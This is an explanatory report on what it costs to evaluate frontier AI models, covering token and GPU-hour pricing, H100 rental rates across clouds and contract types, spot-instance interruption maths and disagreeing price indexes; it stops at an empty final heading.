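# Cloud compute prices and the cost of evaluating frontier AI models

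## What an evaluation of an AI model is and what makes up its bill

An evaluation of an AI model is a planned test of what the model can do or tends to do. AI developers run evaluations on their own models, and so do government institutes and independent research groups. Many evaluations are done for safety and measure, for example, how well a model can find weaknesses in computer systems, or how long a task it can complete without human help. Many leading developers have committed to basing their safety measures on such measurements, as Kwa, West and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

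The tester pays for the computing power that an evaluation uses, either by renting AI chips from a cloud company by the hour or by paying the model's developer for each piece of text that the model processes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the European Union formed in 2024, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide advises testers to weigh thoroughness against cost but leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing power still counts as good practice.

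### One task, from instructions to score

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have a collection of software tasks that includes one that takes a skilled person about 56 minutes. The files provided show the same data in two formats. The job is to infer the conversion rules from these examples and write a short program that applies them.

A model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The tester adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps. The scaffold sends the model the instructions, and the model replies with a command, such as one to list the files. The scaffold has the command run and sends back the result, and this repeats until the agent hands in its work or reaches a limit on text or time.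 The score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test of an agent as covering "the harness and the model working together", where "harness" means scaffold.

The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer that keeps the agent from damaging other systems. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which the testing software runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands into it, while the model runs on a separate system. The tester therefore pays for both the large system that runs the model and the sandbox, which can be a small, cheap computer for a task like the data conversion.

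When the agent has finished, a scoring program can run the agent's code on test data and compare the output with the right answer. Because no person needs to read anything, it is practical to repeat the task, which testers do because the same agent may succeed once and fail the next time. An attempt is one try by a model at one task. (Anthropic and the international network call it a trial, METR calls it a run, and other groups call it a rollout or trajectory.) A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and a pass is one attempt at every task in a benchmark. For its regular measurements of new models, METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 attempts in all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

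### Tokens, chips and two ways to run a model

Developers count and charge for model use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Sellers quote separate prices per million input tokens, which the model reads, and per million output tokens, which it writes. In spring 2026, for instance, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to the price list that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used in an evaluation. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video-editing work, prices those reasoning tokens as output.

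Agents read far more than they write. At each step the scaffold normally sends the model the whole record so far, so the model reads the early part of the record again and again. Suppose that every step adds 1,000 tokens. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 60,000 at the sixtieth, which comes to 1.83 million input tokens for a record only 60,000 tokens long. In general, n steps that each add k tokens require k × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens, so an attempt with twice as many steps uses roughly four times the input, unless the scaffold shortens the record along the way. Logs from real agents show the same lopsidedness. In the construction of *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour by coding agents, the agents under test took in 1,654 million tokens and produced 31 million, a ratio of about 54 to 1. (Many sellers give a discount on text that they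 have recently processed, which softens the effect on the bill.)

Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Cloud companies rent them by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Eight chips used for three hours make 24 GPU-hours.

A tester can run a model in two ways. The first is through an API, a paid interface for sending requests to a model that somebody else hosts. The tester pays per token and never deals with the chips. Outsiders can run most leading commercial models only this way. The second way is available for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set in training) anyone can download. The tester rents or owns chips, loads the model onto them and pays for GPU-hours. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, this way in April 2026, using two types of Nvidia chip in the cloud.

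Testers can evaluate an open-weight model without renting chips, because other companies host such models and sell access by the token. When METR tests open-weight models, it looks for a host and requires that it run the model correctly and keep no copy of METR's private tasks. The international network warns that different hosts may serve versions of the same model with materially different capabilities, so a tester who chooses the cheapest host may end up running a slightly different test.

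### The cost identity

The compute bill of an evaluation then has this form:

Total cost = tasks × attempts per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + environment GPU-hours × GPU price) + grading + failed and repeated work

The quantities inside the brackets are averages for one attempt. The two token terms are the standard way to estimate an API bill, and *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same formula. If the tester hosts the model, a charge for GPU-hours replaces the token terms. This charge is the number of chips times the hours the tester holds them times the hourly price per chip. The tester also pays for idle hours, which an API would not charge for.

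"Environment GPU-hours" are hours of GPU time inside the sandbox, for the agent to use. The data-conversion task needs none, but if a task requires the agent to train a small AI model, this term can be as large as the others. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, budgets over $300 in API charges and about $360 in GPU time for one complete run. The identity omits the CPUs on which most sandboxes run. This seems a safe simplification, since *AgenticVBench* used CPUs for all its media work and still found that calls to commercial models dominated the cost.

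Grading costs almost nothing when a program checks the answer. When the answer is an essay or a plan, testers often use a second AI model as judge, which also uses tokens. The judge's share of the bill is usually small. Building *VeriHarm-Bench* cost $1,224, of which judging made up 3.9% and the agents' attempts 70%. But the share depends heavily on the choice of judge. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cites a benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce published research papers. An attempt at one paper cost about $400 in API charges, and grading it cost $66 with a cheap judge or about $830 with a more expensive one.

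Plans can easily leave out the last term, but it is hard to avoid in practice. METR estimates that its 1,000 or so attempts should take about a day, but it often has to restart some because the testing system breaks or a task needs fixing. Testers also try out instructions and settings before the attempts that count. The international network advises them to do so on separate tasks and suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80% of a benchmark for tuning and only 20 to 30% for the reported score. If 100 tasks are split 75 to 25, a tester who tries four settings on each tuning task makes 300 attempts before the first one that counts. METR tunes on a small set and keeps the larger one for the result, which is cheaper. It is not always clear whether published costs include this sort of spending. Those in *VeriHarm-Bench* may include reruns and unfinished attempts, because they were meant to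 show actual spending.

### Costs that the identity leaves out

People also cost money, sometimes more than the computing. METR had skilled professionals spend 2,529 hours attempting its tasks to learn how long they take a human. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web research, estimates the cost of a comparable exercise at $15 an hour, or $4,950 for 110 tasks of three hours each. At that rate METR's hours would cost about $38,000, and people with five years' experience in software or security surely cost a good deal more. Staff also have to set up each test and read the suspicious attempts, and for METR the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks per model.

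Writing the tasks also costs money. Each finished task in *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, cost $35 to $40 to build, while one attempt at a task cost between $0.17 and $6.55, depending on the model. The full set of 40 tasks therefore cost about $1,500 to create, and running a model through all of them once costs at most about $260. An AI model did most of the writing, so part of the creation cost was for tokens.

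Whoever builds a benchmark pays most of the costs of task-writing and human comparison once, but computing costs recur with every new model. Staff costs also recur, but cloud prices do not affect them. The identity therefore includes only computing costs.

### A worked example

This example uses invented round numbers. A tester runs a model four times on each of 50 tasks, for a total of 200 attempts. Each attempt uses 2 million input tokens at $2 per million and 50,000 output tokens at $10 per million, so it costs $4.00 for input and $0.50 for output. Grading costs $100 for the whole test. One attempt in ten breaks down just before grading, and the tester has to pay to run it again.

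The first column below gives the bill for this test. In the second, each attempt also needs one GPU-hour in the sandbox, at $3. In the third, the sandbox needs no GPU, but the tester runs an open-weight model on four rented GPUs for 75 hours, which comes to 300 GPU-hours at $3 each.

| | Model through an API | API, plus a GPU in the sandbox | Open-weight model on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $900 | $900 | $900 |
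| GPUs in the sandbox | $0 | $600 | $0 |
| Grading | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Repeated attempts | $90 | $150 | $90 |
| Total | $1,090 | $1,750 | $1,090 |
| Total if GPU rental falls to $1.50 | $1,090 | $1,420 | $595 |

Halving the rental price of chips saves the first tester nothing, the second 19% and the third 45%. The first tester may benefit eventually if the developer, which also pays for chips, passes on its savings. Going from four attempts per task to eight doubles all three bills.

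### Price and quantity

The example changes both the price and the quantity. Price is dollars per unit, such as $3 per GPU-hour or $2 per million tokens, and quantity is the number of units the test uses. Markets and contracts set the price, and the tester has limited influence over it. The quantity depends mostly on the design of the test and on the agent, since some agents take many more steps than others on the same task.

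A dollar figure combines quantity and price, so it can mislead when the price is unusual. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents under a running clock, lists a small model, Open-Jev-2B, that took in 18.4 million tokens per task at an API cost of zero, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took in 225,000 at a cost of $0.51. The small model's API cost was zero because it ran on local machines, whose cost the table excludes. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", so its accounts may show little spending even when it uses a very large number of tokens. Another tester repeating the same work at posted prices would pay for all of them.

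Even published dollar figures are often calculated rather than taken from invoices. *AgenticVBench* multiplied logged token counts by list prices to get its total of about $7,477, which covers three attempts at each of 100 tasks across all the agents it compared. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips but priced the tokens at the developer's posted rate to compare its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini. This practice is reasonable because it lets readers redo the calculation when prices change, provided that the token counts are also available. The equivalent calculation is harder for rented chips because a GPU-hour has no single list price. The price of the same chip depends on the provider and on how long the customer commits to renting it.

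## Why providers and contracts charge different prices for the same chip

The Nvidia H100 is useful for comparing rental prices because most companies that rent out AI chips offer it. Nvidia announced the chip in 2022 and has since released faster ones, but many open-weight models still run well on it. In October 2026, a customer could rent an H100 on demand, meaning at a posted price with no commitment, for anywhere from $1.68 to $12.29 per GPU-hour. The prices below come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the company last checked against the sellers' own lists on October 10, 2026. All are on-demand prices except the one for a prepaid block from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

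| Seller | Kind of seller | What the customer rents | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Marketplace | One chip, cheapest offer | $1.68 |
| Runpod, Community Cloud | Neocloud, using outside hosts | One chip | $2.69 |
| Runpod, Secure Cloud | Neocloud | One chip | $3.99 |
| Lambda | Neocloud | Eight-chip machine | $3.99 |
| Nebius | Neocloud | Priced per chip | $4.50 |
| AWS, prepaid block | Hyperscaler | One or eight chips | $5.97 |
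| CoreWeave | Neocloud | Eight-chip machine | $6.16 |
| AWS, on-demand | Hyperscaler | One or eight chips | $6.88 |
| Microsoft Azure | Hyperscaler | One chip | $6.98 |
| Oracle | Hyperscaler | Eight-chip machine | $10.00 |
| Google Cloud | Hyperscaler | Eight-chip machine | $11.06 |
| Microsoft Azure | Hyperscaler | Eight-chip machine | $12.29 |

At least two of these prices have risen since. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed Secure Cloud at $4.39 on November 21, and CoreWeave was charging $8.07 on December 4. The chips also differ a little, because the H100 comes as a plug-in card (PCIe) and as a faster version (SXM) that links directly to other GPUs on a shared board. In November Runpod charged $2.89 for the card and $4.39 for the SXM. The table gives the SXM price wherever a seller lists both, so the version explains little of the spread.

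### Marketplaces, neoclouds and hyperscalers

On a marketplace, machine owners compete on price to rent to strangers. Vast.ai is the largest, with over 17,000 GPUs from 350 hosts, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Its cheapest H100 in October belonged to a host that Vast.ai had not verified. Few verified hosts offered H100s. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs itself, counted nine a day in August and at most two in November. The lowest prices therefore apply to a handful of machines that may be unavailable the next day. A tester who needs eight linked chips for a week probably cannot get them there.

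Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and they rent them out alongside storage, databases and other services. Thunder Compute puts the average H100 price at $4.09 for neoclouds and $10.75 for hyperscalers, but the two groups' prices overlap. The December price at CoreWeave, a neocloud, is higher than what AWS and Azure charged in October for a single H100.

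Runpod's prices give some idea of how much customers will pay to know whose machine they are using. In November, an H100 cost 63% more on its Secure Cloud than on its Community Cloud, which runs on outside hosts' machines. Some testers have little choice but to pay more. METR requires assurance that the host keeps no copy of its private tasks, and an unknown owner with physical access to the machine could hardly give it.

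### What the dearer hour includes

A fast network between machines costs extra. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists $3.99 per chip for a single machine with eight H100s, but $5.54 to $6.16 per chip for a cluster of 16 or more, with a two-week minimum. The larger and longer order therefore costs 39 to 54% more per chip. Besides the network, the cluster customer gets reserved capacity for the whole term, while Lambda's single machines are first come, first served. Runpod's clusters require no commitment and cost only 9% more per chip than its single H100s. This suggests that much of Lambda's premium may be for reserving the capacity, though the two networks may also differ in quality. A tester needs the network only if the model is too big for one machine. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which is enough for most open-weight models but not the very largest.

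Price also depends on location. In October AWS charged 25% more for an on-demand H100 in Northern California than in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. Formal security approval seems to add less. AWS runs separate "GovCloud" regions for US government work, and in August 2026 its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed newer B200 chips there at 4% above the ordinary US price. AWS already has the necessary certificates, though, and a small provider would have to spend heavily before it could offer the same service.

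Storage and data transfer can be expensive for some customers, but they add little to the cost of most evaluations. CoreWeave charges $0.07 per GB per month for shared file storage, so storing a 700 GB model for a month costs $49, less than one hour of its eight-chip machine. CoreWeave and Lambda let customers move data out for free, while Google charges about $0.12 per GB, according to Keenable's *Cheap H100 compute can become expensive once data leaves the cloud*. At Google's rate, a customer who moves out 100 GB every hour would pay an extra $12 an hour. But evaluations mostly produce text. The agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* processed about 1.7 billion tokens, or about 7 GB at roughly four bytes per token. Moving all of it out of Google's cloud would cost less than a dollar.

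Support and reliability are harder to price. Runpod, for example, advertises guaranteed uptime for its reserved clusters but negotiates their prices privately.

Availability may be worth more than any of these. Customers can request a machine at the on-demand price, but often none is available. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, quoted an AWS customer as saying of machines of this class, "Rarely can you ever spin one of these up on demand". The customer said prepaid blocks are the only practical way to get them.

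These extras do not fully explain the highest prices in the table. Adding the full 54% for a networked cluster and another 4% for government-grade security raises Lambda's $3.99 to about $6.40, while Google charges $11.06. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects old list prices. Azure has not changed its price for the eight-chip machine since December 2023, and Google's is about what it was in mid-2023, when H100s were new and scarce. AWS, which charges less than either, announced a 44% cut in June 2025. Large customers often negotiate discounts, which InfoQ notes are typically a percentage of the public price, so a high list price leaves the seller room to bargain. A small tester with no such agreement pays the full list price.

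### One seller, several prices

The contract matters about as much as the seller. Google offered the same eight-chip machine, in the same Iowa data centres, on six sets of terms in October:

| Terms | What the customer accepts | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Google may have no machine free | $11.06 |
| One-year commitment | Paying for the whole year | $7.67 |
| Spot | Google can take the machine back at short notice | $6.29 |
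| Calendar | Fixed dates, booked ahead | $5.20 |
| Three-year commitment | Paying for all three years | $4.86 |
| Flex-start | Waiting until a machine comes free | $4.79 |

Azure's price range was even wider. Each chip in its eight-chip machine cost $12.29 on demand, about $7.90 with a one-year reservation, about $5.40 with a three-year reservation, and $2.27 on spot terms. Its one-chip machine cost $1.29 on spot terms, less than the cheapest offer on Vast.ai.

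SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, written in spring 2026, divides the rental market into three segments by length of contract. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells data on GPU prices and arranges some rentals, so it has direct knowledge of the market but also a financial interest in it.

The short-term segment covers spot, on-demand and anything under three months. Much of this is capacity left over from longer contracts, though Runpod, Lambda and some others make a business of short-term rental. Sellers of on-demand capacity usually fix a price and change it only when nearly all their machines are rented or too many stand idle, so posted prices stay flat for months and then jump. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed eight H100s at $49.24 an hour in December 2025, and IntuitionLabs found the same price in October 2026. By December 4 it was $64.56, a rise of 31%. In early 2026,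 while the price was still flat, SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU and that customers who had machines would not give them up. At such times the posted price is a poor guide to what a new customer would have to pay to get a chip.

AWS's prepaid blocks give short-term customers more certainty. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* explains that a customer can book a block up to eight weeks ahead, for anything from one day to several weeks. The customer pays in full at booking, at that day's rate. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* adds that the machines in a block are close together on a fast network. AWS resets the price regularly to follow supply and demand, and between August and October it rose from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100 per hour in US regions. At the October rate, one H100 cost $143 a day and an eight-chip machine cost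 $1,146. The customer InfoQ quoted had complained in January that blocks cost more than the advertised on-demand price, but by October they cost 13% less than on-demand.

A block ends on time whether or not the work is finished. AWS sends a warning and starts to shut the machines down 30 minutes before the reservation ends, so a tester has to plan for attempts that run over.

The middle segment runs from three months to about three years. SemiAnalysis says that most rentals by value are contracts, with prices negotiated privately. It used a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants to estimate that an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. CoreWeave's on-demand price that spring was presumably still $6.16 an hour, so a one-year customer elsewhere may have paid only 38% as much.

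The comparison is fair only if the customer keeps the chips busy. On Google's terms, a one-year commitment costs less than on-demand pricing if the customer uses the machine more than 69% of the time, and a three-year commitment costs less if the customer uses it more than 44% of the time. Evaluations tend to come in bursts, when a new model appears. A tester who needed the chips for two weeks on each of ten models a year would use them 38% of the time, so on-demand pricing would cost less than either commitment.

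In the long-term segment, AI developers rent whole clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts on four- or five-year contracts. SemiAnalysis equates these sizes to about 24,000 and 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. These customers often help design the cluster and run their own software on it.

### Why lenders favour long contracts

Neoclouds buy their chips largely with borrowed money, often borrowing 70 to 80% of the chips' value. According to another SemiAnalysis report, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), lenders want a customer or guarantor with a strong credit rating, usually a hyperscaler, to commit for about five years and to pay whether or not it uses the chips. The contract then lasts as long as the loan, and the lender gets its money back even if rental prices collapse. The lender also doesn't need to form a view on AI, because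 it is in effect lending to the hyperscaler.

A commitment from a large customer can greatly reduce a neocloud's borrowing costs. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by Meta's commitment, while its bonds without such backing yielded about 10%. In a model by Nishball and colleagues, raising the cost of funding from 5.6% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. A neocloud that rents by the month to many small customers therefore has to charge more, even before accounting for the risk that its machines sit idle.

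Part of the discount on long contracts reflects an expected fall in rental prices. Nishball and colleagues put the GB300's one-year price at $6.75 an hour and its six-year price at about $4.00. They expect the one-year price to fall as the chip ages, so six years of short rentals would average only slightly more than $4.00 an hour. The long-term customer pays less at first but still pays about $4.00 when the chip is old and short rentals are expected to be cheaper.

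Nvidia has started to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum revenue, typically for six years, so that lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit rating instead of a hyperscaler's. This frees the neocloud to rent for shorter terms, and Nvidia takes a share of the neocloud's revenue above the minimum. In one illustration, the neocloud rents out a GB300 for $6.75 an hour, the guaranteed minimum is $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23. The programme could make more short-term capacity available to small customers, although Nvidia's share comes out of the rent they pay.

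### What small buyers can get

In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those asked for up to 100% of the contract's value upfront. SemiAnalysis had reported in the spring that some of the biggest neoclouds no longer rented out single machines. When it looked for 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

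The sums involved are large compared with many evaluation budgets. Eight H100s for a year at the March price of $2.35 cost about $165,000, all of which is due at the start if the customer prepays in full. Lambda's smallest cluster order, 16 chips for two weeks, costs about $33,000. By comparison, *VeriHarm-Bench* cost $1,224 in total to build. Even hourly rental can have a high minimum. CoreWeave rents H100s in groups of eight. Google Cloud's standard rental service offers its one-chip H100 machine only on spot or flex-start terms, so on-demand customers must rent eight chips for $88 an hour.

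Small testers can still rent H100s, but they mostly cannot get the contract price. Runpod and Lambda have recently listed single H100s at $4.39 and $4.29 an hour, respectively, though they do not always have any available.

### When the spot discount stops paying

Spot capacity is the only deeply discounted option that requires neither a long commitment nor a large deposit. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing* recommends it for work that can withstand interruption. The spot discount on eight H100s was 43% at Google and 82% at Azure in October, and 66% at CoreWeave in December. Not every provider sells spot capacity. Runpod does not, and promises that no other customer can displace a running job.

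How much of the discount survives depends on the length of the job. Suppose that interruptions arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, that a job needs T hours of computing, and that every interruption sends it back to the beginning. The chance of getting from start to finish without an interruption is e^(−λT), so the job needs e^(λT) starts on average. All but the last of these end in an interruption, which makes e^(λT) − 1 interruptions. Since there is one interruption for every 1/λ hours of running time, on average,

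Expected running time = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ

With λ = 0.05, or one interruption every 20 hours, an 8-hour job takes 9.8 hours on average and a 48-hour job about 200. The table shows what such jobs cost at half the on-demand price, as a share of their on-demand cost. The last two columns are for a job that saves its progress after every hour of work, where each save takes three minutes.

| Length of job | Expected hours, restarting from zero | Cost compared with on-demand | Expected hours, saving every hour | Cost compared with on-demand |
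|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 9.8 | 61% | 8.6 | 54% |
| 25 hours | 50 | 100% | 27 | 54% |
| 48 hours | 200 | 209% | 52 | 54% |

Without saved progress, a half-price spot machine stops saving money when the job is longer than about 1.26 times the average gap between interruptions. That limit is about 25 hours at the rate used here, 0.05 interruptions per hour, or one every 20 hours. With the actual discounts, it would be about 21 hours at Google, 37 at CoreWeave and 55 at Azure, if all three interrupted equally often. The rate is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At one interruption every 100 hours the half-price limit is about 126 hours, and at one every 5 hours it is about 6. Real interruptions also tend to cluster when demand is high and replacement machines are hardest to find, and the formula leaves out the time spent waiting for one.

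Whether a spot price saves money also depends on the price the tester compares it with. Google's spot price in October was $6.29, well above Lambda's on-demand price of $3.99, so Google's discount saved nothing for anyone who could get a Lambda machine. CoreWeave's spot price of $2.78 is lower than Lambda's October price, but compared with that price it stops saving money at about 14 hours instead of 37.

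A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's progress. Saving checkpoints less often takes less time but loses more work at each interruption. If each checkpoint takes δ hours and the job makes one after every τ hours of work, the time lost per hour of work is roughly δ/τ + λτ/2, which is smallest when τ = √(2δ/λ). For three-minute checkpoints and λ = 0.05 interruptions per hour, the best interval is about 85 minutes, and the loss is about 7%. Reloading the model after each interruption adds a little more.

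Evaluations lose less work to interruptions because they consist of many separate attempts, and a finished attempt is safe once the tester has copied the record elsewhere. In the earlier example, an open-weight model completes 200 attempts in 75 hours on four rented GPUs. As a single job that restarted from zero after each interruption, this would take about 830 hours at λ = 0.05. If the tester runs ten batches of 20 attempts, each taking 7.5 hours without interruption, and loses only the batch in progress, it takes about 91 hours. At half the on-demand price, those 91 hours cost 39% less than 75 uninterrupted hours at the full price.

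Saving an attempt halfway through is more difficult. An interrupted training job can continue from a file of parameters and a few settings, but an agent also changes its sandbox as it works. It may have edited files, started programs that are still running, logged in to other machines on a simulated network or opened connections that will time out. The text record of the attempt is easy to save but does not contain all of this. Running the recorded commands again in a fresh sandbox may give different results, for instance if one depended on the time or a random number. The tester can instead save an image of the sandbox's disk and memory, but every machine in a simulated network then has to stop at the same moment. A pause can also change the test itself. In *The World Won't Wait*, agents work under a running clock, so a 20-minute gap would affect the score.

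Testers can avoid most of this trouble by putting only the model on spot chips and renting the sandbox's computer on demand. If the cloud company takes back the GPUs, the scaffold waits for new ones and resends the record to the model, losing only the reply in progress. This does not help when the agent needs a GPU inside the sandbox, as in *ResearchGym*, because the interruption then destroys the environment too. If such attempts last a day or more, an on-demand machine or a prepaid block is probably cheaper.

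## How rental prices have moved, and why price indexes disagree

Rental prices change quickly, so the October prices above describe only one moment. People who follow the market usually rely on a price index, a single figure that a data company calculates from the prices of many sellers or deals. Several companies publish indexes for the H100 and for the B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. Indexes for the same chip sometimes differ by more than a factor of two, and in early 2026 some showed prices rising while others did not.

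### From one shortage to the next

SemiAnalysis has tracked H100 prices since 2023. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes two series. One gives the range that contains the middle half of one-year contract prices, and the other is a composite index that blends prices from many kinds of seller.

| Period | One-year contract, range | Midpoint | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
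| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | none |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
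| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | none |

The one-year H100 price fell by 44% between early 2023, when the chips were scarce, and October 2025. During the decline, neoclouds had plenty of chips and competed to rent them out before the next generation arrived. The price then rose by 38% in five months to $2.35, which matched its spring 2024 level but was still 23% lower than in early 2023.

The B200 has a shorter and more volatile price history. Tunguz (2026), who writes about technology investing, tracked its rental price using an index from Ornn, a company that builds financial markets for computing power. When the B200 reached the rental market in September 2025, it cost clearly more than the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. By November, new supply had cut the gap to $0.28 an hour. The B200's price then rose 114%, from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April,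 by which time the gap had widened to $1.80.

SemiAnalysis' public one-year figures stop in April. Other indexes put the H100 at $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6% in 30 days, and at $2.95 on November 28, up 2.1% in a week. CoreWeave raised its posted price by 31% at about the same time. H100 prices were probably still rising at the end of 2026, though no single public series covers the whole year.

### What drove the rise

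SemiAnalysis traces the rise to several causes, starting with demand. In late 2025, companies quickly adopted open-weight models, which they can run on rented chips, and this kept H100 prices from falling further. Demand grew much more in early 2026, when companies began running many agents at once. Anthropic's annualized revenue, much of it from coding agents, rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about three months. Image and video generation also grew fast.

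Memory prices, already rising quickly, then began to rise even faster in January, and contract prices for two common types were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than the added cost of the memory. This lowered the expected return on a new cluster, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned purchases. As a result, chips that would have reached the rental market in early 2026 did not arrive.

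Contract renewals took up much of the remaining supply. AI developers kept their H100 and H200 clusters when the contracts ended, some at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Most providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s coming off contract. New chips added little to the available supply, because customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

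This account comes from one firm with a financial interest in the market and relies heavily on anecdotes. The timing of price changes in the firm's survey fits the account reasonably well. The one-year price rose by about 4% between October and January, while demand was using up spare machines, and then by 32% in the two months after they ran out. But agent use, memory prices and renewals all moved in those months too, so one cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed.

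### Why old chips became dearer when new ones arrived

Most people in the market had expected older chips to become cheaper to rent, because a new chip does more work per hour and so should limit what anyone will pay for an old one. If a B200 does twice the work of an H100, a customer who can rent the B200 for $4.00 an hour should pay at most $2.00 for the H100, and that limit falls as the B200 gets cheaper. Financial analysts had used this reasoning to criticise cloud companies for assuming in their accounts that chips would last six years.

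The limit applies only if the customer can get the new chip. In early 2026 most customers could not, and often their only alternative to an old H100 was no chip. The old chips also suit some work well. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s can still be the best value for training, while the largest models run best on newer systems that link many chips together.

Scarcity also raised the price of the B200, and with it the most that was worth paying for an H100. At twice the H100's speed, a B200 at $2.31 would justify paying at most about $1.16 for an H100, and a B200 at $4.95 would justify $2.48. The $1.16 limit is hard to reconcile with one-year H100 contracts, which cost about $2.35 that March. Probably few customers could get a B200 at Ornn's price, and the short rentals in Ornn's index were probably a poor substitute for a year's guaranteed use.

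Older chips can rise in price and still become cheaper relative to new ones. Tunguz interprets the wider price gap between the B200 and the H200 as a sign of depreciation. The late-April figures imply an H200 price of about $3.15, or 64% of the B200's.

### What an index can measure

The simplest index collects advertised rates. Anyone can check these rates, and new customers see them first. But they exclude private discounts, and a seller with no machines left may keep advertising a price. SemiAnalysis argues that advertised rates often change only after contract prices do.

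An index of completed rentals uses the prices customers paid. The records usually come from a limited group of sellers or a trading platform, so the index can be accurate for those sources and wrong for the rest of the market. Large rentals often count for more, which moves the index towards the prices large customers pay.

A survey is one of the few ways to learn the prices in private contracts. SemiAnalysis runs a monthly survey and checks the answers against transactions, including some that it arranges. Such surveys cover deals that never appear online, but they are slow, and outsiders have to trust the firm's choice of respondents.

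SemiAnalysis' composite mixes these methods. Every hour it combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, gives hyperscalers more weight, and rejects any price that jumps implausibly. For the H100 it also includes the contract survey. The result may be too steady. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while the firm's one-year price rose by 38%. SemiAnalysis does not publish the composite's exact inputs, so the reason is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that many short-term sellers ran out of machines without changing their prices. The on-demand column in the same price history reads "Sold Out" from February to April.

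The method also affects which prices appear to move first. Tunguz finds that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, while SemiAnalysis holds that posted prices lag. Both can be true, because Ornn's index tracks spot prices from live trading, not posted on-demand prices.

### One week in October, two H100 prices

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two measures of H100 rental prices from the same week. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 per GPU-hour on October 16. The provisional median of advertised on-demand rates for October 12 to 18 was $3.53, or 29% higher, based on 36 listings by 34 providers.

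EconoTimes does not say who owns either index. The transaction index could be Ornn's. ICE (2026), an exchange operator that plans to use Ornn's index, describes it as tracking "live-traded spot prices", but that description is too general to confirm that the two are the same.

Discounts may explain some of the gap, but a gap would appear even without them. Suppose three sellers advertise the same chip at $2.50, $3.50 and $6.00, and customers rent 80 hours from the first, 15 from the second and 5 from the third. The median advertised price is $3.50. The average price paid, weighted by hours, is $2.83, because customers rented most of the hours from the cheapest seller. The transaction index in October also gave more weight to larger rentals and covered only the faster SXM version of the chip. The advertised sample may have included a different mix of sellers.

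The advertised median is probably the better guide for a small tester who wants a few chips next week, because it is closer to the $3.99 that Lambda and Runpod's Secure Cloud were charging that month. The transaction figure is more useful for judging whether a quote for a larger order is reasonable.

### The B200 at $3.68 or $9.52

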